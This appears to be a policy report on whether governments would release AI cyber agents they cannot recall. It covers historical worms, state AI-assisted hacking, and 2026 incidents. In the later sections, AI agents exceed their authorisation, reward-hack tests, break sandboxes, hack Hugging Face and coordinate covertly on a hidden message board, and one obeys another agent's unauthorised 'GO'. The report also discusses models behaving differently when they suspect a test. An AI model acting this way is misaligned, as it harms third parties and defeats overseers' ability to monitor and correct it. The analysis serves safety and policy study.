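The government also could not call off the attack once it had released the agent. US Strategic Command's definition of deterrence, which the National Academies adopt as a starting point, includes convincing an opponent that "restraint will result in an acceptable outcome". A government that only threatens to release an agent can meet this condition by promising not to release it if the rival backs down. After the release, it can no longer offer that outcome, so the rival gains nothing by giving in.

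The economist Thomas Schelling described two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, making an accident more likely, until the other gives in. A government might do something similar by preparing an uncontrollable agent for release and letting its rival find out. This gives the government a reason to prepare a release and risk an accidental one, but not to release the agent deliberately, because it could then no longer use the threat of release to bargain.

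A government could instead use an AI agent that it continues to direct, or a narrower tool that does one job and stops. Either could disrupt an election, steal data or shut down a company. The main advantage of releasing an AI it could not recall would be a smaller chance of getting caught.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a government scores its options with this formula:

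Value = pB − sD − aR

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the benefit if it does. The chance of blowback is s, and D is the loss it would cause. The chance of attribution is a, and R is the loss from the retaliation that follows.

Suppose p is 0.5, B is 100 and R is 50 for both kinds of agent. A recallable agent is unlikely to cause blowback (s = 0.1) because its operators can stop it, but its channel makes attribution more likely (a = 0.6). An uncontrolled agent is more likely to cause blowback (s = 0.5) and less likely to be attributed (a = 0.4).

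| Cost of blowback | Recallable agent | Uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| D = 80 | 50 − 8 − 30 = 12 | 50 − 40 − 20 = −10 |
| D = 10 | 50 − 1 − 30 = 19 | 50 − 5 − 20 = 25 |

Releasing the agent is worse than doing nothing for a country that would suffer badly from blowback, but a regime with little to lose from blowback may choose release.

The benefit, B, does not affect the choice between the agents, because both are equally likely to succeed. A government that wants the result more has more reason to attack but no more reason to give up recall. Giving up recall is the better choice only if the extra blowback, 0.4 × D, is less than the retaliation avoided, 0.2 × R, which means R must be more than twice D. With R at 50, D must be below 25.

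Desperation therefore doesn't necessarily favor releasing an agent that can't be recalled. A regime that is about to fall may not care about blowback, but it may not care about retaliation either, and then it gains nothing by hiding its role. If D is 10 and R is zero, the recallable agent comes out ahead, 49 to 45. A regime has the strongest reason to release an agent it can't recall if it barely depends on the networks the agent might damage but still fears retaliation if it is found out. North Korea is an obvious candidate, but it earns money from cryptocurrency theft and relies on China, and a rogue agent could harm both.

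Release has only a small advantage even in the second row. That advantage disappears if being unable to correct the agent's mistakes lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.44, or if the victims punish an uncontrolled release more harshly than an ordinary attack, with a penalty of 65 instead of 50.

Nobody could know the formula's probabilities in advance, and they aren't independent, because an agent that spreads widely also gives investigators more evidence. A single figure for the harm from blowback hides the small chance of a disaster. The formula also omits the value of being able to call off an attack in a negotiation. It treats the government as one person, although the officials who approve a release may know less about the risks than the engineers, or may expect someone else to suffer the consequences.

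It also compares only two options. Suppose an agent had no recall channel but had a reliable expiry date, with s at 0.2 and a at 0.4. It would score 14 in the first row and 28 in the second, beating the other two options in both rows. If engineers could make the expiry date reliable, few governments would have a reason to release an agent without one.

### Weapons that spread or leaked

No state is known to have released an AI agent it could not recall, but states have released computer worms that spread further than intended, and one state lost control of its hacking tools when they leaked. The Morris worm, which a graduate student wrote in 1988, is the earliest well-known example of a program that spread beyond its maker's control.

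| Case | Spread | Damage | Stopping mechanism | Consequences for those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Thousands of computers, about 10% of the internet | From $100,000 to millions of dollars | A limit on copying, which failed | A US court convicted the student |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Iran, then several other countries | About 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant | Fixed target criteria and an expiry date in 2012 | Experts widely blame the United States and Israel, which have never officially accepted responsibility |
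| Shadow Brokers release, 2016–17 | Public, so anyone could copy the tools | Other attackers used them, including in WannaCry and NotPetya | None; users had to fix the software flaws | The NSA's own tools helped attackers hit American companies and allies |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Worldwide | Billions of dollars | An off switch in the code, which an outside researcher activated | The United States blamed North Korea and later charged a programmer |
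| NotPetya, June 2017 | From Ukraine across Europe, Asia and the Americas | Billions of dollars | No general off switch | Public blame, sanctions and criminal charges against Russian officers; losses at Russian companies |

A government's command to recall an AI could fail if it had to travel through systems that the AI had disabled. Robert Morris had this problem with his worm, which he did not mean to crash anything. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself again anyway. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, that limit was too weak to slow the worm down, and machines filled up with copies. Morris then asked a friend to send out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. Few people received the message in time, according to the FBI's history *The Morris Worm*, because the worm had damaged the network that carried it.

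Stuxnet is a precedent for a state weapon that operated beyond its makers' reach. It worked inside networks with no internet connection, so it had to carry its own instructions. It searched for specific industrial equipment, followed a fixed sequence when it found a match, and erased itself in 2012. It spread to computers outside Iran, but most of them lacked the equipment it targeted. Its makers accepted that they could not steer it and relied on narrow targeting to limit the harm. The results were modest. Iran had several thousand centrifuges, and the attack delayed its nuclear programme without stopping it.

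The NotPetya worm is the closest example of a release meant to destabilise a rival. The White House described it as part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". The security company ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But the worm also did a lot of damage elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and Rosneft, a Russian oil company, was also hit.

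The punishment for NotPetya was slow and limited. The White House took about eight months to publicly blame the Russian military. It promised "international consequences" but would not say what they were (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). Sanctions followed the next month, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. No state treated the attack as a reason for war. A government could conclude that it would get away with a similar attack. By the logic of the worked example, though, mild punishment makes attacks in general more attractive but gives a government less reason to give up the ability to recall its AI in order to avoid blame.

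If a weapon has an off switch, an opponent may be able to use it. A researcher who had nothing to do with the makers of the WannaCry malware activated its off switch. This was lucky for the world, but a government that wanted its weapon to keep running would see it as a reason to leave the switch out.

WannaCry and NotPetya both used one of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close American ally. A government that released an AI agent would run a similar risk, because an agent that works without its makers needs its model on machines they don't control. Dubber and Lazar argue that someone who obtained the trained parameters could rebuild a MAICA without the rest of the original system. A target country that captured a copy might then have the attacker's weapon.

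### From fixed code to adaptive agents

These cases are good evidence of how governments behave. States have released software they could not fully control and misjudged how far it would spread. Victims have usually worked out who was responsible, but their response has fallen well short of war. None of this depended on how intelligent the software was.

The cases are a much weaker guide to how an AI agent would behave after release. A worm does the same thing on every machine, so one software update can protect millions of computers from it. An agent blocked by an update could try another way in. But a small worm runs on almost any computer and costs its makers nothing to keep going, while a capable agent needs expensive processors and might die out without them.

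An AI agent could also cause either less or more blowback than fixed code. NotPetya had no means of distinguishing a Ukrainian tax office from a Danish shipping company, but an agent might recognise the difference and leave the company alone. It might also reinterpret its orders, which fixed code cannot do, and attack something its makers had never considered.

These cases are also famous largely because they spread or leaked. Operations that stayed within their limits attract less attention, so cyber weapons probably escape their owners' control less often than the list suggests.

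Cases such as Stuxnet and NotPetya also don't show how a government would weigh recall when it had a real choice, because the makers of a worm have few ways to redirect it after release. The makers of an AI agent could stay in contact with it and change its orders from day to day. Giving up that control would be a more deliberate step than any the makers of those worms had to take.

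## What have states done with AI agents so far?

Governments, and hackers who probably work for them, have used AI agents mainly to steal information and produce propaganda. In the best-documented cases, people still chose the targets, and in no case described here did operators deliberately give up the power to stop their agents. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell AI or computer security, so how much weight each claim deserves depends on what the company could see.

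### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using its AI model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

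The operators picked a target and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Several copies of Claude then explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and the final selection of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

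Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it would have missed any time the operators spent elsewhere choosing victims or building the software that gave Claude its tasks. The operators also had to check what Claude told them, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

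Anthropic announced the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Other researchers objected that it had still taken significant human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, published a year later. The objection is fair, since the attack could not move to a new stage without human approval.

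A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the story. Anthropic's full account names no victims and lists no technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks. Anthropic had direct evidence of what Claude did, but the account doesn't explain why the company blames the Chinese state, so the public has to take that attribution on trust.

By the definitions used here, Claude was a directed agent, because it took many actions between approvals. Both its operators and Anthropic could stop it. Claude runs as a service that Anthropic controls, and over the next ten days the company banned the group's accounts as it found them. A government that wanted to release an AI that no one could recall could hardly use a model that an American company can cut off.

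### The attack on Taiwan

The hackers who attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 used eight open-source AI models, according to TechRadar, so no AI company could close their accounts. Over four days, their agents compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records.

Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, uncovered the campaign when it found an archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files. It reported that the agents could change their approach during an operation without human help and held research sessions to look for techniques suited to the systems they were attacking. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times, which saw the findings first, identified the agencies as Taiwanese. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack the next day. The Taiwan case is better supported than the 2025 campaign because a government and a company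 both described an attack, although Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

The link to China is weaker. CyberScoop refers to "suspected Chinese hackers", and there are obvious reasons to suspect them, but the ministry mentioned only an "overseas source", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed where the attackers came from. Its headline is an exaggeration, since the article describes a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Dream's phrase was "near-autonomous", and it stressed how much careful adjustment such a system needs before it works.

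News coverage also overstated the results. TechRadar wrote that the attack went on to "hit" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying that the attacker scanned them for weaknesses, which does not mean the attacker got in.

Dream says the decision to widen the attack to those organisations was made by "the attacker", which could mean a person or the system that person had set up. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose whom to attack and set an objective. He is surely right about the first targets. But if the agents added the later ones without asking, they were already choosing victims inside a foreign government. The agents would still count as directed, assuming that the operators could shut down a system they had built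 and adjusted themselves.

### Russian espionage and propaganda

Anthropic published a much longer account of misuse in September 2026, covering operations it had disrupted since the previous December. According to The Next Web, the account included cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at the time, so the company had a commercial interest in looking vigilant.

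The clearest example of state espionage in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the work of a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make military drones. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

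The group used AI at every stage. When security products began to detect its malicious software, agents rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it. Other agents renewed stolen access and collected data on a schedule, without human involvement. But people chose every target and improved the agents' instructions when the results were poor. Anthropic gives no percentage for the AI's share of the work.

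This attribution is still one company's judgement, but it is easier to test than the one from 2025. Anthropic says that the targets and methods fit Russian state espionage and that its findings agree with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods two months earlier. Anthropic also published technical details that other investigators can compare with their own.

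The same publication describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, chose the topics and talking points and used Claude to write scripts and posts for a local radio station, draft statements for a presidential spokesman and forge government documents. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

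Anthropic traces the work to an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled since late 2023. The evidence is unusually good because an outside project, All Eyes on Wagner, had alerted Anthropic and independently confirmed who was involved. The operation used Claude as a writing assistant, and a person supervised it throughout.

Anthropic describes nine influence operations, most of which reached few real people or none. Those with the widest audience went out through state media that already had listeners. So a government trying to unsettle another country may now find it harder to reach an audience than to write the material.

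### Operations with no known state behind them

A large, skilful hacking campaign no longer suggests that a government was responsible. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used AI to attack 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group in the September account that targeted about 50 organisations, is harder to classify. Thirteen of its agents gathered material on a schedule from public websites, including American military and government sites, and its search for software flaws continued while the operators were away. The material matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Yet two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan province, and the group carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China, which would be strange for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic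 calls the work espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese government.

These agents ran with less supervision than any others described here, but an owner who came back could still cancel the scheduled jobs.

In a month-long operation that began in December 2025, attackers also used Claude against several Mexican government agencies. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that they took a great deal of data, but it names no state sponsor. Although the operation has much in common with state espionage, its scale doesn't show that a state was involved, so the case is useful only as a comparison.

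A government can also hide its role by hiring a company. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its political positions to suit each customer. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work, but it could not identify the customers, so a government could have been among them.

### The supermarket freezers

In the early hours of 2 November 2026, supermarket freezers in several European countries began blowing out hot air after hackers set them to 50°C. Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, reported that the attack affected more than 50 shops in Belgium and others in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A similar attack three weeks earlier had hit about 700 victims in France. Someone also tampered with cold-storage equipment linked to three sites of the French blood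 service, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

Of these incidents, this one looks most like an attempt to unsettle a population, but there is no public evidence that an AI agent took part. Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it did not know whether the attackers had used AI, although it was worried about AI-assisted attacks in general. The attackers may not have needed AI, because most of the equipment was discontinued and no longer receiving security updates, and hackers had tampered with supermarket refrigeration in Russia and Israel in earlier years.

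It is also unclear who was responsible. Nobody had claimed the attacks by 2 November, but two pro-Russian groups did three days later. The Danish civil security agency said it was too early to judge whether they had played any part (B.T., *Pro-russiske hackere tager skylden for cyberangreb mod kølesystemer*, 2026). By 13 November, DomainTools Investigations had reported that France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Andersen (2026) wrote in *Køleskabe ramt i angreb over store dele af Europa* that both Iran and Russia were under suspicion.

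The two waves could have had different attackers, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. The French attribution deserves more weight than the Russian claims, because a hacker group can get publicity by taking credit for someone else's attack. But an attribution means little to outsiders until they can see the evidence for it.

The freezers were part of a wider pattern of unsolved attacks. Europe's main technology industry group had listed recent incidents, and investigators had linked only three of them to a culprit, according to Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026). Governments can apparently avoid blame quite often with ordinary hacking, which weakens the argument that they would give up the ability to recall an AI agent for the sake of secrecy.

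### Where the cases fall

| Operation | Suspected state | What the AI did | What people did | Place among the six cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | China, according to Anthropic | An estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Chose targets, approved each new stage | Directed agent |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | China suspected but not confirmed | A "near-autonomous" intrusion, according to Dream | Set the objective, tuned the system, did some manual hacking | Directed agent |
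| GTG-20006, Ukraine and elsewhere | Russia, according to Anthropic | Work at every stage; no percentage given | Made each targeting decision | Directed agent |
| Radio propaganda, Central African Republic | Russia, according to Anthropic, with outside help | Wrote scripts, posts and forged documents | Supplied the topics and talking points | Humans approve each step |
| GTG-10007, about 50 organisations | None established | Unattended research and collection | Built the system, carried out hands-on break-ins | Directed agent, apparently in private hands |
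| Mexican agencies, from December 2025 | None established | Assisted a month-long data theft | Not public | Comparison only |
| European freezers, October and November 2026 | Iran, according to France; pro-Russian groups claimed it | Unknown | Unknown | None, unless investigators find an AI agent |

The table lists no state operations under deliberate uncontrolled release, loss of control, subverted agents or sheltered systems. Criminals came close to subverting an agent when they fed false instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over passwords. Agents have also broken out of tests at AI companies, but no government had deployed them.

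### What governments are preparing

The public evidence about American plans, by contrast, comes from official announcements and press reports. Just Security describes three steps that the United States took in 2026. In one of them, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, that would allow it to use their models on secret and top-secret networks. The agreements do not show that the military will use the models for attacks, since it could use them to summarise intelligence or plan deliveries.

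In June, news reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version, Mythos Preview, became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that it struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. The news reports don't establish how much freedom the NSA gives the model, so it could be a directed agent or a tool that needs an officer's approval for every step.

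The third step was a presidential memorandum in August that orders a programme in which authorised private companies will spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their computers, under federal control. The companies may not carry out operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that could amount to a use of force under international law.

The definition of a permitted target is broad, covering any foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests unless the group is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". If the intelligence agencies can't produce clear evidence of a link to a government, companies may treat the group as a legitimate target. Read literally, the definition could include a gang that takes only some of its orders from a foreign government. That government might see an attack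 on the gang as an American attack on one of its proxies.

Just Security notes that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents, and reasonably infers that the administration is probably open to companies using them for long operations. Just Security also calls on the officials who will write the detailed rules to require live monitoring and a way for operators to shut the AI down. If a company ran the agent, the government might have to go through the company to stop it, and a delay could matter if the operation was going wrong.

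None of these steps is a plan to release an AI that could not be recalled. The memorandum requires federal control, and the government has shown that it can restrict commercial models. In mid-2026 an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which in practice disabled them for every customer.

This evidence is a poor basis for ranking countries. We know about the Russian and suspected Chinese operations because American and Israeli companies caught them, and about the American programmes because officials announced them or journalists reported on them. None of these cases is an American or Israeli operation against a named victim, but Anthropic is American and Dream is Israeli, and companies may be slower to expose their own governments. A country that runs its own models on its own computers also leaves no records with a foreign company.

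### What secrecy does to the evidence

A government that had released an AI it couldn't recall would have strong reasons to keep the release secret, and the victim might not recognise what had happened. To distinguish such a release from a directed attack, investigators would have to establish that nobody could send the agent new orders, and failing to find a command channel doesn't prove that none exists. In the Anthropic cases and the Taiwan case, the best evidence of human direction came from the AI company's records or the attackers' own files. Without such evidence, investigators might record a deliberate uncontrolled release as a directed attack.

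The lack of a public case is stronger evidence that no government has made such a release if a release would probably have become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% estimate that a government has already done this. Hearing of no case should lower that estimate to about 2% if a release had an 80% chance of becoming public, but only to about 8% if it had a 20% chance.

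A large release belongs nearer the first figure. An agent that spread through many networks and kept attacking after its sponsor had reason to stop would attract investigators from several countries, as Stuxnet did once it had spread beyond Iran. But a small release, in which an agent got into a few machines, achieved nothing and stopped running when someone switched them off, might never be noticed, and the government that sent the agent might not know what had happened to it.

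## How could an AI agent slip out of control, or be pushed out of it?

An operator could lose control of an AI agent if the agent pursues the wrong goal, an enemy interferes with it, or several agents influence each other in unplanned ways. The HACCA paper lists all three, and by the end of 2026 there was a real case of each. In the two best-documented cases, the people in charge could still switch the agents off, so there is much better evidence about how control weakens than about what happens after it is lost.

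### An agent that ignores its limits

Misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its operator intended, often begins in training. A developer rewards a model for results that look like success, and the model finds a way to get the reward without succeeding at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early game-playing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. More capable models find more elaborate ways to cheat, and if training rewards those too, the models are likely to try them again.

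The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered misalignment in July 2026, in the test where an agent running on Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, as it normally did then, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) concluded that the model had caused no real-world harm.

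Confusion might partly explain the model's behaviour, since its reasoning often described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 again gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

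An agent like this is still working on the task its operators gave it, but it gives too little weight to the limits they set. A government might find this kind of failure hard to spot, because the agent would seem loyal. An agent ordered to disable one military network might break into a hospital's network on the way and justify this by reasoning that the hospital was part of an exercise.

Impossible tasks seem to make the problem worse. In another AISI test, a setup mistake had left the exercise without a solution. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems from the internet. AISI reported that the attempt did no damage and set off a security alert. A government could give an impossible order without realising it. For example, an agent told to disrupt an election that runs almost entirely on paper would find few computers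 to attack, and might look for something else to disrupt.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test. This is the best-documented case of agents leading each other into unplanned behaviour.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, both qualities that a military would probably want in a cyber weapon.

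OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could install software only through a service on OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally keep its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

Agents found that they could use the software service to leave notes for each other, and later that they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to training runs in May.

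| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other, then reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26 June to 4 July | Gained administrator access to the software service and overloaded it until it failed | Staff traced an alert to the test on 27 June but decided not to stop it |
| 5 to 7 July | Lost their message board in the clean-up | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some flaws and resumed its hacking tests |
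| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder and removed it |
| 13 to 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the test and publicly admitted its role |

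Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

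The agent that started the message board had a task with no solution, which was common. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes in a summary that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to produce the flag for any task.

That would have been enough to pass. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They spent the following days trying to fool the scoring system or learn how it worked, which led them to attack Hugging Face.

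OpenAI (2026) first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that most of the agents focused more on the scoring system. Even with the agents' written reasoning, it took weeks to establish why they attacked.

The agents got in by combining login credentials they had found exposed on the internet with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, took credentials for several internal services and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. In its July updates, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on other online services, two of them only to read data.

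Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI that sorts real security warnings from false ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, removed the intruder and informed law enforcement. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The staff used an open-weight model on the company's own computers instead.

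OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when it found that they had stored some of the stolen credentials. By 23 July it had stopped all work with the research model's family and locked away the model files, except for one version that it overlooked until six days later.

### How the agents influenced each other

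Testing a single agent would have missed much of this behaviour. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and carried on, though nobody with authority had approved it.

The agents also developed a rough chain of command. One of them handed out about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed its assignments on. Of the 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because its models had learned to cooperate in other training and carried the habit over to a setting where it wasn't allowed.

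METR's account has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and covered only one week of activity. To read the enormous transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created, although those the researchers found were small tests and easy to notice.

### Disobedient but not rogue

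The agents went beyond their authorisation, and some of them recognised it. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but kept looking for a solution. But OpenAI could stop the agents throughout, so they were not rogue in the sense used here. The models ran on OpenAI's computers. The programs they left on Hugging Face's servers only carried out instructions from the agents, and received none once the agents were gone.

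For much of July, OpenAI lacked a different part of control, the ability to see what its agents were doing. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not realise it needed to.

The agents came closest to outlasting a shutdown through what they left behind. They had a new message board within days of losing the old one. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access. A rogue system might survive in a similar way, with each group of agents leaving tools for the next, but in this case the next group existed only because OpenAI started it.

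OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that adding the standard instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran itself afterwards, when it knew what to look for. They are also less reassuring about cyber weapons, because a government would have to remove at least the safeguards that stop a model from hacking, and its agents might then behave more like the ones in the test than the ones OpenAI sells.

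### Later tests

Newer models seem less likely to leave a sandbox. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

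This is a large improvement on the model from the AISI incident. But the test measures whether a model takes advantage of an opening, not whether it could break out of a well-built sandbox. A low rate can also produce many failures in a large operation. If 1,200 agents had the same opening, a rate of 3.1% would mean about 37 breaches. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

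A more basic problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't show how strongly the model suspected a test, or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

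To find out whether test awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic searched for signs of it inside the model during its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the signs were connected to a particular choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust the 3.1% figure.

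A test could badly underestimate how often a model breaks the rules if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose that a model breaks the rules 3% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate will be about 4%. In real use, if nothing suggested a test, the rate would be 30%. The testers couldn't distinguish this model from one that breaks the rules 4% of the time everywhere.

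A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use, if it takes more risks when it thinks nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when its targets were real.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, and a government would rely on it to decide whether an agent was ready to use. An agent may recognise that a military exercise is a test. It could follow the rules in every exercise and break them in a war, or mistake a war for another exercise.

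### Interfering with a rival's AI

An enemy could also cause a loss of control deliberately. Research has shown that people can tamper with AI models to make them behave in ways their owners never intended. The criminals who tricked an AI company's testing system into handing over passwords did something similar on a small scale. The "GO" message at OpenAI points to a related weakness, because the agent accepted an order without checking whether the sender was authorised to give it. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

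A state that could tamper with a rival's agent would probably prefer to steer it. But it could also change the agent's goals and then withdraw, leaving the agent under nobody's control. For a government that wants to destabilise a rival with an uncontrolled AI, this has some advantages over releasing its own. The rival has already paid for the agent, connected it to important systems and given it permission to act. The sabotage may also look like an ordinary fault.

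The rival could still switch the agent off, but the damage would last until somebody noticed the problem and was willing to do so. At OpenAI, which has its own security team, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led the company to stop them. An electricity company might take longer, and it might hesitate to switch off an agent if it no longer had enough staff to run the grid without one. The owner also couldn't rule out tampering just by testing the agent, because a model that recognises tests might behave well in them.

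The saboteur would also be taking a risk, because it would know even less about how a rival's altered agent might behave than about one it had built itself. Altering a military agent would be especially dangerous. A rival's cyber weapon may already have instructions, tools and stolen access for attacking the saboteur, so weakening the weapon's limits could bring about the attack that the saboteur feared. A civilian agent that works only inside the rival's territory would be a safer target.

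### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

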